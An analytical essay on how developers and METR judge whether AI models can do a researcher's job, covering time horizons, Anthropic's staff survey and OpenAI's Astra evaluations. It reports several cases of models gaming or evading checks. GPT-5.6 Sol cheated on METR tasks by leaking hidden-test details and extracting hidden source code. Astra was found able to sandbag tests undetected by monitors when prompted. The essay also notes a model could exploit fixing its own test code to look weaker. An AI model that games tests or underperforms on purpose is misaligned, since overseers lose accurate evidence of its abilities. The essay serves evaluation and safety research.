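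OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) provides some evidence on choosing research questions. It sorts the text that agents produced for the company's researchers by kind of work, and very little of that text was high-level planning. However, planning may require less text than code, and researchers may prefer to do it themselves.

In the November report, OpenAI also asked researchers where the central ideas for its models came from, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) gives their answers. Researchers working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the central ideas for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex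 suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These are employees' recollections of work on their own company's product, but they suggest that AI had begun to contribute to research ideas, at least in pretraining.

### Colleagues, history and changing instructions

A researcher's assignment usually depends on what colleagues tried last year and what the team has agreed to avoid. It may change halfway through if someone gets an unexpected result.

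METR's randomised trial in early 2025 showed how much this background can matter. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20%.

The trial measured how much AI helped people, not whether it could replace them, and it didn't isolate collaboration from other causes. One plausible reason for the slowdown was that the developers knew their projects, including the unwritten standards, far better than the AI did. They then had to spend time reviewing and correcting its suggestions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models in the trial, had a 50% horizon of about an hour on METR's tasks, yet AI saved the developers no time on average.

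The result is now mainly of historical interest. In February 2026, METR published data from a second trial, in which developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones took about 4% less. Both estimates were consistent with no effect. METR also considered the data unreliable because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without it. AI would probably have helped a lot on those tasks, so the true savings may have been larger.

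Agents can also lose track of instructions during a long project. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested acknowledged their rules at the start but later ignored several. Both papers exceeded the conference's length limit, and one agent never used the paid review it was instructed to get. A manager can remind a junior colleague of such things in a sentence. METR's tasks don't include reminders, so its time horizons don't show how much a model would improve with ordinary supervision.

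This omission could therefore make a horizon overstate or understate how well a model would do the job. A model might fail because it doesn't know a team's history, or succeed because it can ask someone. Some requests for help now go to AI instead of colleagues. OpenAI's September report mentions several teams that held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. An agent that can solve such problems takes over some of the help colleagues gave one another, even if it performs poorly in meetings.

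An AI may also need less skill at working with people to be dangerous than to replace an employee. If AI replaced all of a company's researchers, many of the meetings they held to coordinate would no longer happen. The AI systems would still have to divide up work and share results, but they could do so in ways that would be inconvenient for people. A threshold based on replacing one employee in a human team might therefore require social skills that a largely automated laboratory wouldn't need.

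### Fifteen minutes on OpenAI's own tasks

Researchers' real assignments require breadth, judgement and collaboration all at once. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, uses OpenAI's September data on such assignments to argue that AI is much less independent than horizons suggest. OpenAI's agents succeeded without human intervention on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam uses this figure to estimate an 80% horizon of roughly 15 minutes for January to July 2026. He adds that July's results were similar to the average for the period.

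METR estimated an 80% horizon of about three hours for Claude Mythos Preview, 12 times as long. Naam also reports gaps of 16 and 44 times, but neither compares OpenAI's tasks with a directly measured horizon. One uses a horizon he derived from a general capability index, and the other uses a forecast. He acknowledges that the kinds of task also differ.

The chart in OpenAI's report supports Naam's estimate of the level of unaided success better than it supports a flat trend. It combines the results from January to July, so it can't show whether unaided success changed from month to month. July was similar to the average, which is some evidence against a large rise, because steady improvement should have put the last month well above the average. OpenAI writes that success rates generally increased over the same months at several task lengths. Unaided success could still have been flat, because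 OpenAI's success rates include work that researchers had to steer, as they did in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

The data are also less precise than a 15-minute figure suggests. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the uncertain cases. OpenAI also estimated, rather than measured, how long a person would have taken. Naam's measure counts a task as a failure if a researcher stepped in, even if the agent would have succeeded alone. Researchers may step in because they are impatient or have changed their minds.

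OpenAI's November figures show a clear rise in unaided success on longer tasks. The last two rows of the table give rough estimates of the horizons, made by fitting METR's curve to each month's two success rates. The fit treats the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoints of their ranges.

| Agents working without help | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2-4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
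| Success on 4-8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these estimates, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Naam could therefore be right that the tasks agents complete reliably stayed at about 15 minutes long, even though agents became much better at tasks of several hours. A company would see a lot of progress if it was willing to check agents' work and discard half of it, but little if it wanted to leave them unsupervised.

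The 80% estimates are fragile because they are extrapolated from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the estimated 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes instead of 16. The 50% estimate would have changed by only about five minutes.

OpenAI also warned that some of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate, Infobae reports. If researchers learned which two-hour tasks suit agents, the success rate would rise without a better model. If they delegated harder two-hour tasks, the figures would understate the improvement. OpenAI's September report describes researchers delegating longer and more high-level work over time, but it doesn't show which effect was stronger among tasks of the same length.

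### A lower level or slower growth

Real work could be harder than METR's tasks by a constant factor, which would not change how fast time horizons grow. A company could correct for this by lowering or raising its duration threshold, depending on what it wanted the threshold to show.

If horizons on real work grow more slowly than those on METR's tasks, no fixed correction will stay accurate. Suppose horizons double every four months on METR's tasks and every eight months on real work. In two years, the first would grow 64-fold and the second eightfold, so a 12-fold gap, like the one between three hours and 15 minutes, would become a 96-fold gap.

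Kwa and colleagues found some support for the constant factor when they first introduced time horizons. They rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make work "messy", such as a changing environment, irreversible mistakes, and the need to coordinate with others in real time. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of similar length, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves.

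Even the messier half of the tasks was fairly tidy. The average task had about 3 of the 16 messiness features and none had more than 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. The result shows that moderate messiness didn't slow progress on tests up to early 2025, but not what happens with research messier than any task in the set.

METR's comparison across fields also gives mixed support. Task horizons were much shorter for computer use than for programming but grew at a similar rate, while those for self-driving grew much more slowly. Developers can easily create and score practice tasks for both programming and computer use, and METR expects this to make benchmarks easier for models than real work. Developers may also build benchmarks in fields where they expect rapid progress. Either tendency could make horizons grow faster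 on benchmarks than in real work.

In METR's review of SWE-bench solutions, the share that maintainers would accept appeared to rise more slowly than the share that passed automatic tests, although METR considered this finding only suggestive. OpenAI's figures, taken at face value, also suggest slower growth. The estimated 50% horizon on its research tasks doubled about every five months, compared with about three months in METR's trend since 2024. But that difference is unreliable too, because the delegated tasks changed.

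80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AI that is as capable as people in all areas. A developer could do much to resolve this question with records it already has. It could draw tasks at random from its researchers' plans, including tasks that nobody would normally give to an agent, and time people who know the projects as they do some of them. Successive models would attempt the same tasks without help, and the researchers who needed the work would decide whether to accept it. Because the tasks would stay the same, changes in what researchers delegate to agents couldn't affect the trend.

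Such a test would have to keep its tasks and their solutions out of the training data and include enough tasks to measure the 80% horizon as well as the 50% one. It would also need questions that take weeks, since a model could keep improving at afternoon-long assignments and still abandon good ideas too early in a longer project. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with more papers and newer models. If those models do better at the engineering but still give up on the research question within hours, growth in task length will poorly predict when AI can do a researcher's job.

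## How developers have judged whether a model can do the job

Anthropic and OpenAI have both had to decide whether a model could do a research job, and neither tested the whole job. Anthropic gave its models short research tasks until the models did too well for the tasks to be informative, then relied mainly on its staff's opinions. OpenAI scored its models on parts of research work, such as fixing bugs. In September 2026 it announced that it had an "automated research intern", and supported the claim largely with data on how much its researchers use AI.

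### Anthropic's tests for a junior researcher

A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 explains how the company decided whether the model had reached AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. An internal team called Takeoff Intel tested the model and wrote a report on its findings. A separate team criticised that report before the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy made the decision. Anthropic tested versions from several stages of training, including some without safety training, and used the highest scores any of them achieved.

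The tests included hard problems from SWE-bench Verified and two in-house sets of AI research tasks. One set covered language-model training, time-series forecasting, a new compiler and kernels, which are low-level programs that run on AI chips. Anthropic had chosen scores in advance below which it could easily rule out AI R&D-4. Opus 4.6 roughly reached these scores and exceeded most of those set for short tasks. Anthropic had already met the requirements that came with its 2-8 hour checkpoint, so it could no longer rule out the research job by showing that a model failed the checkpoint.

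Anthropic still concluded that Opus 4.6 was below AI R&D-4. It described the threshold as very high, because a junior researcher must be reliably competent over long projects as well as able to do most short tasks. It believed that Opus 4.6 lacked the "broad, coherent, collaborative problem-solving skills" of a remote research engineer, even when given the same information and access. That is a plausible reading of "fully automate", but high scores on short tasks could not show whether the model met that standard. Anthropic therefore based its decision mainly on impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of employees.

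Scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, made the decision harder. Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well on the kernel task with experimental scaffolding as with Anthropic's standard version. Anthropic conceded that models with highly effective scaffolding might be close to AI R&D-4, and some of the employees it surveyed thought this would already be true of Opus 4.6. A company can build better scaffolding after releasing a model, so a model that is below the threshold at release might later exceed it without further training.

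Anthropic also disclosed that its staff, short of time, had used Opus 4.6 extensively to fix the software for the model's own tests and to analyse the results. A model could in principle exploit this to appear less capable. Anthropic did not consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6, because it had found no evidence of dangerous goals, but warned that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

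### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic surveyed 16 employees and reported that none believed Opus 4.6 could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering role, with either current or near-future scaffolding. Anthropic relied on the same survey in a wider risk report that month. METR reviewed the part of that report about automated research, and Anthropic showed METR the survey questions.

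According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the most important question put to employees was whether Opus 4.6 could be a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements in scaffolding and tools. The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five did not directly answer the question even after the follow-up. METR therefore objected to the claim that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. It proposed saying that 15 employees put the chance below 50% after follow-up and that one did not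 directly answer.

Following up made sense if people had misunderstood the question, but Anthropic contacted only those whose answers implied higher risk. An employee who chose the lowest answer because she imagined a harder job than AI R&D-4 required would have had no chance to correct it. METR, which had seen only summaries of the conversations, rated this a minor problem and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. Some employees misunderstood the threshold even though junior researchers at their own company define it.

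METR considered the answer options a more serious weakness. If all 16 employees had believed there was a 45% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher, they would have chosen the same answer as people who put the chance at 1%. A 45% chance is far too high for a company to say it has ruled out the possibility. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

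The survey was also small. Even if the 16 respondents were a random sample of the staff and all gave the same answer, up to about 17% of all staff could still disagree, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 100 respondents, that figure would fall to about 3%. But a larger survey would not help much if the respondents had barely used the model. METR was especially sceptical that people who had spent little time with a model could estimate how much it would improve with better tools, and it recommended reporting what access each respondent had and for how long.

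The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic named ASL-4, its next level of safeguards, in the title, and told employees at the start that their answers were one of its main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The label above the key question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this could lead employees to understate what the model could do. But in METR's 2025 trial, developers believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down, and employees who made the same mistake would overstate how close the model was to replacing a colleague.

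### Agreement with the verdict but not the evidence

METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not automate the research job, and that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low. But it wrote that it would probably have disagreed about the risk based only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It relied instead on its own measurements of the model, and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating an important scientific field.

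The second kind of evidence is available only after release, too late to decide whether the model needed better safeguards first. METR's review also came too late for that decision. METR formally began the review on 6 March and sent Anthropic two finished versions on 27 April, more than two months after the release of Opus 4.6. METR noted that the review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had by then. Anthropic could also veto publication, but it did not, and it removed nothing from the text.

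METR was less sure that a correct verdict on the junior job would be enough to show that the overall risk was low. Anthropic treated a model's ability to do AI research as an early sign of whether it could automate research in any field, including fields that could produce weapons. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it, such as a comparison of how models perform against experts in different sciences. It also pointed out that AI could do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the overall direction. Progress might then speed up enormously without the full automation that AI R&D-4 requires.

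The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reacted similarly in his post *Claude Opus 4.6*. He thought Anthropic was right to release the model under its existing safeguards, but was alarmed that it had based the decision on an employee survey when its usual methods could no longer rule out the higher level. He also considered every other company's system worse.

### Sabotage reports regardless of the verdict

Anthropic had expected this difficulty when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. It warned that confidently ruling out AI R&D-4 was becoming harder, partly because the model was approaching or exceeding the upper limits of the company's tests. It also said that parts of the threshold involved "fundamental epistemic uncertainty" or needed better forms of measurement, problems that more tests of the same kind would not have solved.

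Anthropic therefore committed to writing a sabotage risk report that met the AI R&D-4 requirements for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It published the report on Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, and admitted then that ruling out the threshold required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

Under the commitment, Anthropic no longer had to decide whether a model could do a junior researcher's job before writing the report. It only had to decide whether the model was clearly better than Opus 4.5, which is much easier. The company already had the security standard that AI R&D-4 required, so both of the threshold's safeguards would have been in place even if it misjudged whether a model could do the job. It might write some reports for harmless models, but that is much less serious than failing to examine a dangerous one.

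A sabotage report offers protection only if its reasoning is sound, and the public can't check all of it. Anthropic removed some text from the public version because it might help people misuse AI or reveal commercial secrets. It gave the full text to its internal stress-testing team, other technical employees and some external reviewers. METR, for example, read a version with five passages missing from the public one.

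Two weeks after publishing the report, Anthropic rewrote its policy and began to define its research threshold partly by the pace of AI progress.

### Astra and 41 research bugs

OpenAI has relied on scored tasks instead of a survey. It concluded in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) that Astra did not reach the company's High threshold for self-improvement, which is equivalent to giving every researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant. It used five evaluations that it had introduced with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

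OpenAI discusses its Internal Research Debugging Evaluation in most detail. The evaluation uses 41 real bugs from the company's own experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix. It also includes six tasks in which a model has to rediscover misaligned behaviour or a faulty training environment without being told what to look for. OpenAI expects debugging to be an early sign of research ability because it requires searching through a lot of information but not building new infrastructure. Bugs also waste computing power and delay results, so a model that fixes them could speed up research a great deal.

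Astra scored 78.05% (32 of 41 bugs), which was better than GPT-5.6 Sol but below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High. It was between one and nine bugs short, depending on where OpenAI had set the threshold. With only 41 bugs, the 95% confidence interval for Astra's true success rate is roughly 63% to 88%, treating them as a random sample of similar bugs. If the threshold were 80% or 85%, a different selection of equally hard bugs could have put Astra above it.

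The other four evaluations test separate parts of AI development.

| Evaluation | What the model has to do | How OpenAI scores it |
|---|---|---|
| KernelGen 1P | Write and speed up kernels for OpenAI's own hardware | Correctness, and speed compared with a baseline |
| NanoGPT | Make a small language model train faster on one chip | Share of the training time saved (72% for the best human solution) |
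| PostTrainBench Lite | Train an open base model to do well on a chosen benchmark, with one chip and five hours | From 0 for no improvement to 1 for matching a reference model |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine-learning competition problems | Rank compared with a set of strong solutions |

OpenAI reported that Astra performed strongly on kernels and was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at speeding up training. It cautioned that improving a small training run does not show that a model could design and operate a very large one. All four evaluations give the model a definite goal and a score to improve, so they don't test its ability to choose what to investigate.

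These evaluations replaced older, flawed ones. Models were starting to saturate Monorepo-Bench, and a saturated test can't be used to rule out that a model has reached a threshold. OPQA turned out to contain problems that nobody could solve under the test conditions. Such problems lower every model's score and can make a capable model look safely below a threshold.

### From bugs to a mid-career engineer

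OpenAI does not explain how Astra's score of 78.05% on 41 bugs translates into the value of a mid-career engineer. Experienced researchers had eventually fixed every bug in the set, but the card describes no attempt by mid-career engineers to fix the same bugs under the same conditions as Astra. Astra is already better than such engineers at this part of the job if they would typically fix 60% of the bugs, but clearly worse if they would fix 95%.

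OpenAI may have set the indicative threshold high on purpose. Debugging is only one part of an engineer's work, so a model might have to be much better than an engineer at debugging to make up for what it can't do elsewhere. That would be a reasonable argument, but OpenAI would have to make it before anyone could check whether the threshold is in the right place.

The High threshold is also about a model's impact on the whole research staff compared with 2024. The five evaluations measure only part of that impact, namely what a model can do on a set problem. Three days after publishing the card, OpenAI released extensive data on how its researchers were using agents, but the card's section on self-improvement uses no such data. OpenAI could have asked how much longer its researchers' work would take with only the tools of 2024. The answer, though uncertain, would have addressed the threshold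 as written.

A low score is good evidence of low ability only if the model was trying. OpenAI found that when testers pushed Astra to, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected by the company's monitors. This evidence came mainly from cases where OpenAI had told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI therefore can't assume its monitors would detect a later model holding back. The finding doesn't suggest that Astra held back on the 41 bugs, and overall OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions.

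OpenAI has also judged its smaller models to be below High in self-improvement. It reached this conclusion for new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna in the system card for its August updates, and for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. The September decisions were fairly easy because both models scored slightly lower on the debugging evaluation than the models they replaced.

The appendix with those results also describes Astra's debugging score as below the Critical threshold, while the main text of the card puts it below High. Both statements can be true, since a model below High is also below Critical, but someone who read only the appendix could wrongly conclude that Astra had reached High.

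### The automated research intern

On 6 September, three days after placing Astra below a mid-career engineer, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the goal it set in autumn 2025 of building an automated research intern. OpenAI uses "intern" to mean a system that people direct and that can do "well-defined research tasks", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

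The two announcements do not conflict, since an intern is worth less than a mid-career engineer. But the definition of the intern is much closer to a duration threshold than to a role threshold, because it specifies a kind of task, its length and the presence of a supervisor. A human intern also gets to know a team, improves over the summer and sometimes notices problems that nobody asked about. OpenAI's system could meet the definition without doing any of this.

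The definition also doesn't specify a success rate. A system that completes one in five of its tasks "can" carry them out in one sense, but few managers would keep an intern who completed so few. This omission makes the claim almost impossible to refute. Anthropic's 2024 checkpoint also lacked a success rate.

Much of OpenAI's evidence concerns how much work agents do. By mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a workday. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked. The median researcher's model use was worth more than $600 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and use at the 90th percentile was worth more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those rates come to $150,000 and $1.75 million. OpenAI's own costs may be much lower. It also counts managers and infrastructure staff as researchers.

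These figures show that researchers find agents useful, but an agent-workday measures how long an agent runs, not how much research it completes. An agent that runs for eight hours and fails counts as a full day, while one that does a person's eight-hour task in an hour counts as an eighth of a day. The figure of 3.1 could therefore be far too high or too low as an estimate of the human labour the agents replace.

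OpenAI reported other signs of faster work. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025, although the available computing power had also grown significantly. Researchers posted fewer requests for technical help in a main internal channel, and they apparently hadn't moved those requests to another channel run by people. OpenAI acknowledged that its measurements were preliminary and that research as a whole would probably speed up less than one might infer from them, because the work that agents can't do becomes the bottleneck.

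Success rates are more relevant to the definition. They generally rose between January and July, but a human intervened at least once in over half of the successful 4-8 hour tasks. This is compatible with work "under human direction", and most human interns need at least as much help. However, the interventions make the result less impressive, because the person who intervened may have supplied the idea that made the task succeed.

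The 4-8 hour tasks are also too short to prove the claim. Three working days are 24 hours, three to six times as long, and OpenAI's written account gives no success rate for tasks of that length. Based on the success rates OpenAI later published for agents working without help, a rough estimate is that October's agents would complete 17% of 24-hour tasks and March's 3%, if success continued to fall along METR's curve. Success with human help should be higher, but it is unclear from these data whether it would reach half.

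OpenAI's description of the goal seems to have changed before the company declared success. In March, Heaven (2026) reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that OpenAI was aiming for an "autonomous" research intern that could handle tasks of a few days. By September, OpenAI was describing work under human direction. Both descriptions could fit a system that takes an assignment from a person and then works alone. But "autonomous" would overstate the independence of agents that needed help in most of their successful 4-8 hour tasks.

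Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and graded the result. An outside group could have tested the claim by collecting well-defined research tasks of two to four days, giving them to the system with a fixed amount of supervision, and publishing how many it completed. OpenAI did publish its methods and some of their limitations, which makes the claim easier to criticise but does not replace an independent test. It also wants the law to require companies to track their progress publicly.

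An exaggerated claim about the intern would have had little direct effect on safety, because no threshold in the Preparedness Framework mentions an intern. But if a regulator adopted the same definition as a trigger, a company could argue for years about whether its system had met it.

### What a test, a survey or usage data can miss

The companies used different evidence for each decision, but all of it was about something narrower or less direct than the job.

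| Date | Model or system | Standard | Company's verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | AI R&D-4 | Below | Staff survey and impressions of long tasks |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna (updated versions) | OpenAI, High | Below | Tests under the Preparedness Framework |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, High | Below | Five sets of research tasks |
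| 6 September 2026 | OpenAI's agents | Automated research intern | Reached | Usage data and success on researchers' tasks |
| 22 September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | OpenAI, High | Below | Research tasks, compared with earlier models |

A company can repeat scored tasks with every model, and an outsider who had the tasks could check the result, but they cover only work that somebody has turned into a problem with a known answer. Employees can consider the rest of the job, including how a model behaves in a long project, but their answers depend on how the question is worded and what each of them thinks a junior researcher does. Usage data come from real work, but they also depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate, how much they like the tools and how much the company lets them spend.

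Companies also have an interest in the answer, though which answer suits them varies. A company avoids the cost of new safeguards if it judges its model to be below a threshold, but if it has publicly promised to build an automated intern by a certain month, it benefits from judging that it has done so. In the first week of September, OpenAI judged both that its own AI was below a threshold and that it had reached the intern goal. Both conclusions were convenient for the company, but that doesn't show that either was wrong.

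Comparing one model with another avoids some of these problems. Anthropic could be much more confident that Opus 4.6 outperformed Opus 4.5 than that it fell short of a junior researcher. OpenAI could place GPT-6 Sol below High partly because the model did no better than one already rated below High. But a comparison can rule out a threshold only if the new model is no more capable than one the company has already cleared. It can't settle the difficult cases, which are models better than all their predecessors.

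### The case for expert judgement

Anthropic defended its reliance on opinion by noting that it already used expert judgement for other dangers, such as biological weapons. It said it might build longer tasks, but might also have to rely more on experts to assess research ability. A task that takes a person several weeks is expensive to create and slow to run, and models may reach the top score soon after it is ready. An experienced researcher who has worked with a model for a month has already seen it attempt many such projects.

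Experts can also recognise failures that don't show up in a score. The agent that Kirgis and colleagues tested produced working code and complete papers, but experts rejected the papers, partly because the experiments were poorly motivated. A checklist of completed technical steps would have made the agent look far more capable. If a threshold refers to a researcher's job, the people who do and supervise that job are naturally suited to judge whether a model can do it.

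The verdict on Opus 4.6 was also probably correct. METR and Mowshowitz both accepted Anthropic's conclusion despite their objections to the survey. But this is only weak evidence that the judges were reliable, because Opus 4.6 may have been so far below the threshold that almost any method would have given the right answer. A reliable method would also give a different answer for a model that could do the job. Anthropic's survey might not have done so, because its lowest category was broad and its follow-ups were one-sided.

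Anthropic used experts more rigorously in a biology trial for Opus 4.6. It divided 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology into a group that could use the model and a group that had only the internet. They had up to 20 hours over three days to design new biological workflows, and several experts graded their reports independently. Anthropic had registered in advance that it would consider the result worrying if the groups differed significantly and at least some participants fully succeeded. The group with the model scored about twice as high, but the experts did not broadly agree that any single workflow was highly creative or likely to succeed.

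Such trials still depend on judgement. In another biology trial, Anthropic previously treated an average of fewer than 4.5 critical errors, out of a possible 18, as an important sign of growing ability. After more analysis and advice from experts, it lowered the limit to 1.8, which made it harder for a model to cross. The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, above both limits, so the change did not affect the verdict. Anthropic published both limits, so readers can check this.

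A company could run a similar trial for a research job. It could give a model the same assignments as several new employees for a month, with the usual supervision, and ask experienced researchers to grade both sets of work against a standard they had agreed on beforehand. The graders would probably recognise much of the model's writing and code, so the comparison would not be fully blind. The trial would also be slow. Opus 4.6 was released less than three months after Opus 4.5, so a month-long trial and its grading would have taken up much of the time between them.

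Surveys are faster, and METR's suggestions would make them more informative with little extra effort. METR recommended finer-grained answers, a larger sample, and neutral wording that doesn't mention abilities Anthropic does not expect to see. It also encouraged Anthropic to report evidence that does not depend on opinions about a model, such as changes in the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms and in its spending on each input to AI research.

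## How well task length can be measured at the frontier

A duration threshold should avoid most of these disputes about surveys and job titles, because nobody has to decide what a junior researcher does. METR's method worked well on most 2025 models. It has worked much less well since February 2026, when the best models began to complete some of METR's longest tasks.

### The ceiling of METR's tasks

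To estimate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. If a model passes most one-hour tasks and fails most ten-hour ones, its horizon must lie between those lengths. If it also completes some of the hardest tasks, METR can set a lower limit on its horizon but has little basis for an upper one. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes this problem with Claude Opus 4.6 and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In a progress report from the same month, METR (2026) called even its enlarged set of tasks "nearly saturated".

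By May the problem was worse. Metavert reports that METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. If a model completed three of those five, and the five were a random sample of tasks that long, its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. METR added a warning to its public chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

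| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 75 to 350 minutes | 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (cheating counted as failure) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 8 |

The upper end of the interval that METR reported for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is less than six hours, far below the 20 hours METR considered too low for danger, so it could call the model low-risk without settling the exact figure. For Mythos Preview, even the lower end of the interval is above 8 hours, so the model could do tasks at the top of Anthropic's 2-8 hour range about half the time. But the interval includes 20 hours, so the model could be on either side of that line.

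The upper end of the interval for Mythos Preview is 55 hours, far below the proposed two-month limit of 334 working hours. This is weaker evidence that the model falls short of the limit than it looks, because METR's set had no task longer than 30 hours. Beyond that length, the upper end depends on the assumption that success keeps falling along the same curve.

In April 2026, METR announced early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark on which AI agents completed some coding tasks that take weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program. These results are consistent with Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Its 80% horizon was roughly 1 hour 10 minutes, and the curve through the two horizons gives it a 24% chance of completing an 80-hour task. Rebuilding an existing program is also unusually easy to check, because the original shows what the copy should do.

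Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a larger update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title also says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff did not consider any of them useful. That task has no answer key, so METR had to use its own researchers as judges and lost some of the objectivity that makes measuring in hours attractive.

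### Whether cheating counts

In June 2026, a single scoring rule changed GPT-5.6 Sol's measured horizon more than twentyfold. The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with its standard agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. On one task, the model put code into its interim submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

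METR normally marks such attempts as failures, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours. Marking them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because that left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the result.

The rule for scoring cheating can change a model's measured time horizon a lot when only a few long tasks determine where the success curve crosses 50%. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if the evaluator excludes those four tasks.

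No rule for scoring cheating is obviously correct. Failing a model that cheats may understate its ability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly, but passing it gives it credit for work it didn't do. The choice also depends on which danger is being assessed. A faked result is useless to a company that wants AI to do research, but skill at finding hidden files could help a model survive outside human control. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so two evaluators could get different time horizons even with the same tasks and scoring rule.

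METR did not consider any of its three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, because of the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. For this model, METR did not rely on the number of hours to answer the question that a duration threshold is meant to answer.

### Choices in the analysis

A measured horizon can also change after testing ends. METR (2026) reported in March that a penalty mistakenly included in its software had made every curve slightly too shallow. Correcting the mistake cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A model with a measured horizon of 9 hours could have dropped to 7.2, back inside the 2-8 hour range.

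METR then tried several other reasonable ways to analyse the results for Opus 4.6.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Treat every task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 hours |
| Adjust for errors in the task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leave out the tasks that are public | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Leave out the public tasks and adjust for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

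Oddly, better results on short tasks would lower Opus 4.6's horizon. The model occasionally failed very easy tasks, and fitting those failures made the curve shallower. A shallower curve also falls more slowly as tasks get longer, so a few mistakes on five-minute problems can make the model appear better at long tasks and add hours to its horizon.

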